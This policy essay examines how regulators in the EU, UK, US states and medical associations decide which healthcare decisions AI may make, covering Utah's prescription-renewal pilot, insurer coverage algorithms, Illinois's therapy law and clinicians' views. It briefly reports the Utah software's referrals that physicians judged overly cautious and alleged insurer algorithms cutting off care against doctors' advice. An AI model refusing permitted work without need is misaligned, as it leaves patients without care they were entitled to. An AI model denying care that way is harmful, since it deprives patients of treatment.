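In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the EU's AI Act where the high-risk duties do not apply directly. The Commission could then add similar requirements to device law. If the EU adopts the proposal before August 2028, the Act's Article 14 might never apply directly to most AI in medical devices.

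### The UK and the WHO

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software mainly through device law. Its guidance on apps says that software may fall outside regulation if it only gives a clinician reference information. Software that interprets data may be a device if the clinician does not review the raw data. This test resembles the FDA's criterion on review. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare.

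The World Health Organization (WHO) can only advise governments. Its *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021) says that people should remain in control of healthcare systems and medical decisions. In its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, the WHO recommended that AI in healthcare meet standards on matters such as dignity and autonomy, regardless of the technology's risks or benefits. The FDA, by contrast, bases its level of scrutiny largely on risk.

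### Do these rules separate facts from values?

American device law often regulates software that answers factual questions while exempting software used in decisions that depend on patients' values. Software that checks an ECG for an irregular heartbeat is subject to FDA oversight, even though the question is factual. The kidney software is exempt, although patients with kidney failure may have to choose between dialysis, which can prolong life, and care without dialysis that aims at comfort.

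Suppose that an elderly patient would live for 30 months on average with dialysis and 18 without it. She gives a month on dialysis a utility of 0.5, because of the hours in hospital and the exhaustion afterwards, and a month without it 0.9. Her expected utility is

30 × 0.5 = 15 with dialysis,

18 × 0.9 = 16.2 without it.

Software that ranked a patient's options by survival could put dialysis first even if she would be better off without it. The FDA's criteria allow a ranked list like this if the doctor can see its basis. A careful doctor who read the underlying studies might notice that they measured only survival. But in its guidance, the FDA doesn't explicitly ask developers to say how they weighed survival against comfort, or to let the patient change the weights.

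The FDA has good reasons not to sort software by how much its advice depends on values. It can test an ECG reader against the correct diagnosis, but it cannot use a trial to find the correct utility for a month on dialysis. It is also easier for doctors to discuss with a patient whether dialysis is worth it than to check an ECG pattern they cannot see. And if a government agency approved particular weights, it might impose them on patients who disagree, as the liver score does.

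That defence depends on doctors and patients noticing the weights. The FDA could make this easier without judging the weights itself. It already expects developers to explain how their software ranks treatments, so it could also ask them to list which outcomes affect the ranking, how much weight each one gets and which important ones are left out. If the kidney software's developers disclosed that its list is based only on survival, the doctor would know to ask about comfort.

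## Which decisions have laws handed to AI or kept from it?

Medical device law governs whether a company may sell a piece of medical software. Other laws govern who may write a prescription, refuse to pay for treatment or offer therapy, and in the US most of them were written on the assumption that a person does these things. Legislators and officials have recently begun to let software do some of them or to explicitly require a person. Utah lets software prepare prescription renewals and plans to let it issue them alone. California bars software from refusing care as medically unnecessary, and Illinois bars it from talking to clients as a therapist would.

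### Renewing a prescription in Utah

Doctronic is a company that runs a health chatbot. In October 2025 it signed a 12-month agreement with Utah's licensing division and its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend state rules for companies testing AI. The office published the terms in *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). They allow the software to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already written it, but not to start a drug or change a dose. The list of about 190 eligible drugs covers common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and excludes controlled substances.

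A renewal has five steps:

1. The patient proves her identity through an outside verification service.
2. She sends a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The software checks her name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The software looks her up in Surescripts, a national prescription database. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that are due.
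5. The software either approves the renewal or refers the patient to a Doctronic physician.

Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician themselves.

The agreement reduces the physicians' role in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software sends renewals directly and physicians review all of them afterwards. After that, physicians check only 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

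According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot would originally have advanced after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications has to reach 250 separately, and the office must approve the move. Because the state changed the rule, news reports have disagreed about whether the 250 covers all drugs together or each class of drug.

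The change makes the test stricter, since 250 safe renewals of allergy tablets are little evidence that renewing blood thinners is safe. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250 in one group, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 250, or 1.2%, by the usual rule of thumb for a 95% upper limit.

*States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported on 4 November that a licensed practitioner still authorised every renewal request. The original term ran to October 2026, though the state can extend it.

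### What the first months showed

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate.

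The 91% is the more useful figure because a second opinion that physicians seek only after a disagreement can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review.

The software declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of its clinical referrals and called the rest overly cautious. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the licensing board, calls this caution good. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

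How readily the software should refer patients to a physician is partly a value judgement. Suppose a needless referral delays a patient by a day, and renewing a drug she should have stopped is 19 times as bad. By the same formula as the treatment threshold, the software should refer her whenever the chance that the renewal is wrong exceeds 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. Someone who thought the wrong renewal was only nine times as bad would set the limit at 10%, and more patients would get their drugs without seeing a physician. The agreement sets benchmarks for how often physicians agree with the software, but it doesn't specify how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

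### The licensing board's objection

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board advises the state on regulating doctors, and its members had learned of the pilot only after it began. They argued that a clinician should reassess the patient at every refill, because doses, side effects and other medicines change. Without reassessment, a patient can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

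Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, gave AP the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. His point also applies to the trade-off between bleeds and clots, where a typical patient's threshold for taking the drug was a 4.4% risk of another clot. If her risk is 6%, she should take it. But if an ulcer then doubles the added risk of bleeding, her threshold doubles to 8.9%, and she should stop. Renewing the prescription would no longer give her what she wants, even though her values haven't changed.

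The state refused to suspend the pilot. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied to the board a day later that a physician was reviewing every refill and that the programme therefore already met the standard of care. That is a reasonable answer about patients in the first phase, but a weak one to the board's main objection, which concerns the refills without a physician that the pilot is meant to reach.

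In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed the medical details in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office concedes that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected but not test results, blood pressure or doctor's notes, and that such information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. But it points out that other routes to a refill have gaps too. Covering doctors often approve refills in batches with little review, and Utah pharmacists can supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The office acknowledges that this comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist at least talks to the patient face to face.

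The office decided not to require a full medical record. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could shut out the people the pilot is supposed to help. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and that it write down why any patients decline.

Part of its reasoning is that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory tests. This is hard to accept, because the list includes metformin and levothyroxine, the standard thyroid drug, and the same memo lists kidney tests for people on metformin, and thyroid tests, among the things a full record would add. For patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the memo also proposes requiring current laboratory results, questions about bleeding before each refill, and a physician's visit at about 90 days. The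 state has since removed flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (for headaches) from the list.

### How much would easier renewals help?

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, thinks Utah's pilot deserves analysis rather than outright dismissal. She points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that many long-term prescriptions hardly change, and that patients who email for a renewal are asking busy doctors for unpaid work. In rural Utah, the nearest doctor may be far away.

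Doctronic and the state both cite an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2026, the legal scholars Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen and the physician Ravi Parikh pointed out that easier renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. According to Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*, they note that people also stop taking medicines because of cost, side effects or complicated regimens. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and he includes some people who can't afford the drug in that figure.

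The benefit also depends on who uses the service. A renewal based on a few questions is probably better than none for someone who would otherwise run out of blood pressure tablets, but it removes a check for someone who would otherwise have seen her doctor. According to the May memo, nobody yet knows what share of users falls into each group. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, recorded no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. The office had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

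### Does federal law allow it?

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. One question Gerke, Cohen and Parikh raise about federal law is whether Doctronic's software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. Doctronic would find it hard to claim the exemption for clinical decision support, because its chatbot deals with patients. The company regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell AP whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

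The other question is whether software can legally authorise a refill. The federal drug statute requires a "practitioner licensed by law" to authorise it, and Gerke reads this as meaning a human being. She told Technology Networks that the pilot might be breaking federal law but that the FDA had taken no enforcement action.

In Utah, a licensed physician's name is on every refill, and the physician approves it either directly or through a protocol set for the AI. Direct approval fits the statute easily. Approval by protocol is more doubtful, because in the third phase the named physician would never see most of the renewals. In the agreement, the state addresses this by promising not to enforce its rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician merely for being the named prescriber, provided the physician has no direct contact with the patient.

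Patients keep their right to sue, but according to the May memo, Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for medical malpractice and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals. It now forbids companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the software. Doctronic's pilot in Utah would meet the first condition at most, because it seems to have gone without FDA review.

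### First prescriptions for acne

Doctronic's software only continues a treatment that a clinician chose. On 5 October 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software also chooses the initial treatment. In the pilot, described in HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a patient scans her face with an app from Nolla Health and fills in her medical history. The software scores the acne from clear to severe, picks one of eight creams or gels and prepares the prescription.

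For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out, though the state's published rules for this stage require two physicians. For the next 400 patients, the software will send prescriptions itself and a physician will review them weekly. Later, a physician will check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. To leave the first stage, Nolla must show that physicians agree with the software at least 95% of the time and that the software has never missed a condition that should stop it from prescribing. These conditions include severe acne, pregnancy and being under 18.

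The state seems to have learned from its dispute with the licensing board. Nolla met the board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Acne cream is also a sensible place to start, because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient who dislikes them can stop using it. Choosing the first drug gives software more authority than renewing an existing prescription, but a poor choice of acne cream would usually do less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner.

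Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two other pilots that began with the same announcement. August AI will handle refills, and Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Physical therapists will review the plans at first.

### Refusing to pay for care

Insurers decide whether to pay for treatment. In the US, they can refuse if they consider it medically unnecessary, sometimes before the patient has received it. The patient can still pay for it herself, but few people can afford a month in a nursing home, so the refusal often determines whether she gets the treatment.

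Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover more than half of the people on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Since January 2024, a federal rule has required these plans to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, including her medical history, her doctor's recommendations and her clinical notes. A physician or another suitable health professional must review the case before a plan refuses care as unnecessary.

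The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told insurers in February 2024 that they may use algorithms to help decide coverage if they follow Medicare's rules. An algorithm that decides from a large data set instead of the patient's own record does not comply. Suppose software predicts that a woman recovering from a broken hip will need 17 days in a nursing home. If she still can't climb the stairs to her flat on day 17, her insurer cannot stop paying just because the predicted stay is over, even if 17 days is an excellent estimate of the average for patients like her.

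California went further with Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025. It also requires software to use the patient's own clinical information, and it bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on the basis of medical necessity. Only a physician or another competent licensed professional may do that. The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool" as well as AI, but it does not stop insurers from approving requests automatically.

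Treating approvals and refusals differently makes sense for the patient, because a mistaken refusal can deprive her of treatment, while a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money. But it isn't neutral, because everyone who pays premiums shares the cost of unnecessary care. The law also has limited reach, because many large US employers pay for their workers' care themselves, and federal law exempts those plans from most state insurance rules.

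### UnitedHealth and Cigna

Two disputes helped create the demand for such rules. No court has settled either, though people often describe both as settled. The first concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. They allege that the company used the software's predictions to cut off payment against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict helps staff plan care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed, including one for breach of contract, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

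The lawsuit also alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, because about nine in ten refusals were reversed when patients appealed, but appeals cannot establish the error rate for all refusals. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, 100 patients appeal and 90 of them win. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 9%, if only those 90 refusals were wrong, to 99%, if all 900 refusals that nobody appealed were wrong too. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the rate among appeals may be far above the overall rate. Even so, many patients who did not appeal would probably have won.

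Senate investigators published firmer numbers in October 2024. UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Refusals rose while the company was automating more of its reviews, but the investigators did not show that nH Predict caused the rise.

The second dispute concerns Cigna. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx compared each test or procedure with a list of acceptable diagnoses, and doctors then signed refusals for the mismatches in batches. Cigna says that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it reviews claims only after patients have been treated. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a judge allowed part of their case to continue.

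A law limited to AI might not have covered PxDx, so California's broader wording matters. But doctors signed Cigna's refusals, so a rule that only a doctor may refuse would not by itself have prevented them. The requirement to consider each patient's individual circumstances protects patients better, because nobody can do that in 1.2 seconds.

### Medicare's own experiment

CMS has brought AI reviews into traditional Medicare, which had rarely required approval in advance. Its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) model began in January 2026 and is due to run for six years in six states. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of services that CMS thinks doctors overuse, such as some skin substitutes and keyhole surgery for worn knees. Only a licensed clinician can decide that a request fails Medicare's requirements, and doctors can resubmit a rejected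 request.

CMS pays these companies a share of the money their reviews save. It also adjusts the payment for the quality of their work, but the basic incentive favours refusal. A clinician's sign-off may not remove that incentive, because the company still designs the software that flags requests as doubtful. CMS could test for this by having independent clinicians re-examine a random sample of refusals, and it could publish how many were wrong.

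### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois drew its line through the therapist's working day. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, lets therapists use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing. They may also use it to help keep records or analyse anonymised data, but they need the client's written consent before using AI in sessions that they record or transcribe. The therapist stays responsible for all of it. The law bars a therapist from letting AI:

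- make independent therapeutic decisions
- communicate therapeutically with clients
- produce treatment plans or recommendations that the therapist has not reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

Illinois's ban on detecting emotions stands out because it forbids data analysis and not just decisions. A therapist there could not use a program that estimated from a client's voice how likely she was to be depressed, even though the program would make no choice about her care. AI can draft a treatment plan if the therapist approves it, even though a plan depends much more on the client's values than such an estimate does. One client may want relief from panic attacks as fast as possible, while another would accept slower progress to avoid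 reliving a trauma.

Nevada passed a similar law in 2025. According to a summary by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board, it bars AI from providing mental healthcare, limits professionals to administrative uses of AI, and allows fines of up to $15,000. Utah again took a different approach, with a 2025 law that permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies can do with users' data.

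If some therapy chatbots work, the Illinois approach keeps people from treatment that could help them. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College reported a trial with 210 adults in which people who used a therapy chatbot, Therabot, improved more than people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations, and a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, so the trial doesn't show that Therabot can replace a therapist. But many people in Illinois who want therapy are on a waiting list or have no therapist at all. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so they can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot that nobody designed for therapy, but they lose access to products that companies built and tested for it.

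### What each law protects

| Law or programme | What software may do | What a person must do | Main thing it protects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utah's renewal pilot | Renew listed drugs, eventually without prior review | Start drugs, change doses, handle referrals | Safety, alongside access |
| Medicare Advantage rule | Help to assess a request | Review refusals based on medical necessity | Individual assessment |
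| California's SB 1120 | Approve requests, help to assess others | Refuse, delay or change care on grounds of necessity | Individual assessment and the physician's authority |
| Illinois's therapy law | Administration, records, drafts for approval | Talk with clients and make therapeutic decisions | The therapist's licence and relationship with the client |

These aims lead to different rules as software improves. If the aim is safety, good enough test results are a reason to give software more authority, as in Utah's phases. Individual assessment also depends partly on accuracy. A program that read a patient's whole record might assess her better than a hurried reviewer, although California would still require any refusal to come from a person. Test results matter least in Illinois, because a program can't get a licence there however accurate it is.

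None of the four laws directly separates facts from values. The insurance rules come closest to protecting the patient's individual situation, but they require the insurer to consider her medical facts, not how much she minds pain or dependence. A plan could consider her whole record and still apply a standard of medical necessity that she had no part in setting. In Utah, a patient who asks for a renewal has at least shown that she wants the drug. The chatbot already asks her about side effects, so it could also ask whether they are still worth putting up with and refer her to a physician if she is unsure.

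### The spread of state laws

State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in healthcare in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the consultancy Manatt Health, cited by Tanner. By the end of July, governors had signed 33 of them in 22 states. The count includes any AI bill that affects healthcare, not only those about who may prescribe or refuse care.

States are moving both to restrict AI in healthcare and to allow more of it. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed their own limits on AI in insurance decisions in 2025. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for companies testing AI, as Utah does, and AP reports that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed licensing AI medical services outright. Many of those bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI and attributes the resistance mainly to health workers'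 economic fears. Those fears may be real, but the Utah board's points about ulcers and changing doses don't depend on doctors' incomes.

Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, told Tanner that companies facing 50 sets of rules may decide smaller states are not worth the trouble. He also said nobody knows whether a sepsis program is good enough if it is right 95% of the time, or 80%, or 70%. The answer depends partly on what care patients would get without the program, so a rural state with few doctors could reasonably accept lower accuracy than a city with many.

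Utah is considering what should replace its temporary agreements. Its slides for the licensing board list four possibilities: AI that works under a physician's supervision, a licence for AI with a monitored "digital residency", evidence from structured trials, and continuous monitoring of each model throughout its use. When the office asked the board to help judge new pilot proposals, about 40 were waiting.

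## What do clinicians want to keep in human hands?

Utah's medical licensing board wanted a clinician to reassess each patient at every refill. The large medical associations go further and want a physician in charge of almost everything AI does in clinical care, including data analysis. In recent interviews, doctors and nurses set different limits, usually based on how dangerous a mistake would be and who would be held responsible for it.

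### The medical associations

The World Medical Association is an international federation of doctors' organisations. The central rule of its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) is "physician-in-the-loop", which means that a licensed physician must review any AI output, and have final authority over it, before it affects a patient's care. The rule covers diagnosis as well as treatment, so a physician would have to review both an estimated risk of prostate cancer and a recommendation to have a biopsy.

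If the rule were applied strictly, clinics could use the autonomous eye test only if a physician checked every result. But the statement's preamble allows AI to work independently on specific, well-defined tasks if people remain accountable. It doesn't explain how AI can work independently while a physician reviews every output.

The American Medical Association (AMA) took a similar position at its annual meeting in June 2026. *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* says that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. The AMA also opposes letting insurers replace physician review with AI when they decide what to cover. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that delegates want laws requiring autonomous tools for diagnosis, prescribing or managing care to work at the direction of the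 treating physician. The final phase of Utah's renewal pilot would probably break such a law.

The AMA's voluntary framework of 13 October 2026 is more flexible. It concerns AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps themselves. In *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, Kallur quotes its main principle, that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence". The framework advises clinicians to ask what an agent does, what evidence shows it can do this, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is accountable.

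The two AMA positions are compatible if an agent that performs well can take on a wider range of tasks but must still work under a physician. No amount of evidence would then allow it to work without one.

### What doctors and nurses say

The American Medical Association's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026) reports that 81% of the physicians it surveyed use AI at work, up from 38% in 2023, mostly to summarise research and document care. They expect AI to help most with diagnostic accuracy and efficiency, but 88% worry about losing skills.

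The survey's published findings do not separate diagnosis from ethical or end-of-life decisions, so they can't show how many physicians would accept AI for the first but not the second. They suggest that many physicians care about who uses the software as well as what it does. Nearly half strongly oppose patients using AI to interpret their own scans or pathology results, even though interpreting a scan is data analysis.

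For *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* (2026), Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues held seven online focus groups with 38 intensive care nurses from two Istanbul hospitals. The nurses responded to five scenarios, including one in which AI gave persuasive but misleading advice.

The nurses welcomed help with documentation, transport and dose calculations. They saw AI alerts as useful prompts, but wanted to check them against the monitor and the patient before acting. They were much more cautious about robots that act by themselves. One nurse said that a robot should not give medication, though better technology might make it possible under his supervision. Others would not let a robot touch a patient or enter the room without a nurse. Another would not trust AI with children, because even a tiny mistake could kill a child.

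These nurses would let a machine calculate a dose but not give it. This distinction between informing and acting has little to do with values, since giving a drug that a doctor has already prescribed rarely requires weighing one good against another.

The nurses also tied authority to accountability. One pointed out that nurses question even doctors' orders, so they could hardly follow AI without question. Another said that nurses would be at fault if a patient was harmed because they had followed AI blindly. But 92% of the group had rarely or never used AI for problems in intensive care, so they were mostly predicting how they would behave.

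*Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar attitude among 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany, interviewed between November 2025 and February 2026. They were fairly willing to let AI agents handle appointments, paperwork and coordination, but were more worried about clinical tasks that involve uncertainty, risk or professional judgement.

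The clinicians expected to remain responsible for whatever the AI agents did. One physician said they could not tell a patient that the AI was to blame. Nurses expected to be the ones who noticed a mistake and stepped in. Several people thought the work would shift from doing tasks to watching the software do them, which could be just as tiring. Some feared gradually losing control of their work, while others saw supervising AI as a new role for their profession.

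### Triage and the end of life

*Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven German hospital physicians. Unlike most of the Istanbul nurses, they had all used the kind of AI they were discussing, in their case a program that helps choose antibiotics for sepsis. All seven said that AI should not replace physicians as clinical decision-makers, and most did not expect to lose autonomy. The study was mainly a test of the interview questions, and the interviews took place in mid-2024, so it is weak evidence about what doctors in general think now.

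The physicians disagreed about triage. One thought AI would be good at it because triage depends on hard facts that are easy to quantify. Another thought AI could not do it because someone has to examine the patient, and software only processes the numbers.

Both physicians were talking about how to assess patients accurately, but triage also involves a value judgement. Suppose an intensive care unit has one free bed and two patients who need it:

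| | Chance of survival without the bed | Chance of survival with the bed | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient A | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Patient B | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

The bed should go to patient A if the hospital wants to save as many lives as possible, and to patient B if it puts the sickest first. A doctor might correct the percentages after examining both patients, but can't determine from the examination which rule is right.

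One of the seven physicians said AI could not make end-of-life decisions as a human can, because a human sees what patients and families need at that moment. This physician thought AI would capture that kind of information poorly. This objection is also about data, even though end-of-life decisions depend heavily on values.

### Accountability

One argument for keeping value judgements in human hands is that only people can be held accountable for them, for example by losing a licence or paying damages. A nurse in Istanbul argued that such decisions should not be left to AI because it would bear no responsibility if they were wrong.

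But the people and companies behind the software can be held responsible for it. The World Medical Association wants developers, physicians and healthcare organisations to share liability according to their roles. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that AMA delegates adopted a policy on 9 November 2026 saying the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective AI product harms a patient. The AMA also wants laws to protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice.

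These proposals are in tension with the demand that physicians keep final authority. The AMA's October framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, a physician who can overrule every output deserves much of the blame for approving a bad one. It is reasonable to hold vendors liable for faults that no physician could have spotted, but this means that physicians are not the only ones who can be accountable.

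Product liability does less to protect patients from bad value judgements. If the kidney software ranked dialysis first for a patient who would have preferred comfort, it would still have worked as its developers intended, so she might struggle to prove that it was defective. She needs someone who can explain why the software gave survival so much weight and who can change that weight. A hospital could do this by publishing the weights and hearing complaints. Accountability therefore requires someone to answer for the weights, but not necessarily a clinician who sets them for each patient.

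### Fitting the individual patient

Some clinicians also argue that a value judgement has to fit the patient it affects. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, says that patients deserve decisions guided by a physician who understands their individual needs. In the Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta writes that automating a diagnosis cannot settle whether the patient can afford the treatment, can tolerate it or even wants it.

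The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall developed this argument in 2019, using as her example IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that ranked cancer treatments. She warned that if such a program has fixed and hidden values, medicine could return to paternalism, with a computer instead of a doctor deciding what is best for the patient. She still saw a role for software in treatment decisions, but called for "value-flexible" systems that respond to each patient's goals and help doctors and patients discuss them.

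UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in 2025, tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. According to Gupta, clinicians set the targets and limits, and the software works within them. This separates the goal from the method, but the clinician sets the goal, whereas McDougall wanted systems to respond to the patient's own goals.

A more flexible system could ask the patient with kidney failure how she rates a month on dialysis, and then recalculate. Her 18 months without dialysis were worth 16.2 to her. If u is her utility for a month on dialysis, 30 months of it would be worth the same when

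30u = 16.2,

which gives u = 0.54. If she had answered 0.6 instead of 0.5, the software would have recommended dialysis.

Answers to such questions can change with the wording, so the gap between 0.5 and 0.6 might not mean much. A good doctor might notice the patient hesitating and ask what dialysis would stop her from doing. But software could detect a near tie and ask more questions, or pass the case to a doctor. The need to fit decisions to the individual patient is a strong objection to software with one fixed set of values, but a much weaker objection to software that asks patients about their own.

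### The relationship with the patient

Some clinicians doubt that questions from a machine are enough. Patients often don't know what they want until they have talked it over with someone they trust, and a person who knows them may notice fear or pain that they haven't mentioned. At the 79th World Health Assembly, the World Medical Association and other health professions' organisations said that AI must support, not replace, the relationship between patients and health professionals. A nurse in Istanbul said that patients in intensive care often have only their nurse for support.

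But many people have no such relationship. Utah's pilot is partly for adults who have no primary care provider, and Mache and colleagues describe persistent staff shortages in health systems worldwide. Someone without a doctor who wonders whether a drug's side effects are worth it may have to choose between using software and deciding alone. If every autonomous tool had to work under a treating physician, as the AMA wants, that person might not get the software either.

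Gupta worries that people who cannot afford a doctor will get only AI. A government could also use software that helps people without a doctor as an excuse not to train more doctors. That risk is a good reason to keep expanding access to clinicians, but expanding access doesn't help a patient who has to make a medical decision this week.

A shortage of clinicians is a weaker reason to let AI decide in intensive care, where staff are already at the bedside. But even there, much of what the nurses described, such as touch and reassurance, is care rather than decision-making. A nurse could comfort a frightened patient while software compared the patient's options. The relationship between nurse and patient is therefore a better reason to keep people present than to give them the final say.

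### Performance and standing

Clinicians' objections often combine the claim that AI decides badly with the claim that it has no right to decide, even if it would choose well. A clinician who would still object if the software performed perfectly is making the second claim.

| Objection | Source | Would better performance answer it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tiny mistake could kill a child | Nurse in Sengul and colleagues | Yes |
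| AI cannot examine the patient | Physician in Grosser and colleagues | Yes |
| AI cannot see what a dying patient's family needs | Physician in Grosser and colleagues | Yes, if it could learn to see this |
| AI bears no responsibility | Nurse in Sengul and colleagues | No |

The American Medical Association has also objected to AI having the standing of a physician. Its answer in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* is "Not AI". A licence depends partly on competence, but a rule that excludes AI altogether applies however competent the software becomes.

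Objections about AI's performance may not last. Gupta cites a 2026 study in which the autonomous system MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 simulated cases, compared with 78.1% for physicians. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes a viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA* predicting that AI alone will probably do better at cognitive medical tasks than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the viewpoint, run a digital health company and an investment firm, so they have a commercial interest in the prediction. The AMA also has an interest, because it represents the physicians whose authority is at stake.

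Even if the prediction is right, it would not give AI the right to decide for patients. A neighbour who understands risk better than a patient does has no right to consent to surgery on her behalf. Accuracy in diagnosis is also weak evidence that software weighs survival against comfort as the patient would. The AMA's principle that AI should earn authority through evidence is easier to apply to diagnosis than to values, because no trial can determine how much a patient should value each outcome.

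The neighbour example also applies to doctors. The World Medical Association describes the physician as the final decision-maker, which makes sense when a physician checks a diagnosis or refuses to prescribe something dangerous. But a patient who is able to decide has a better claim than her doctor to judge whether longer life is worth the hours on dialysis, so keeping that judgement in human hands should mean leaving it to her.

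A patient might want software to make a value judgement for her, just as patients sometimes ask a doctor or a relative to choose for them. The WMA's statement says that patients should be able to refuse AI and ask for a purely human assessment where feasible, but it gives no similar right to a patient who would rather follow the software than her doctor. If value judgements should stay human out of respect for the patient's autonomy, it is hard to see why she should be free to delegate them to a doctor but never to a machine.

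## Does a clinician's final say keep the decision human?

The World Medical Association wants a physician to have final authority over every AI output, and the EU's AI Act will require that people be able to override high-risk systems. But a physician can have the final say and still approve almost everything the software recommends. She may trust it too readily, stay too close to its first suggestion, choose from a list that leaves out the best option, or lack the time or power to overrule it.

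### Accepting wrong advice

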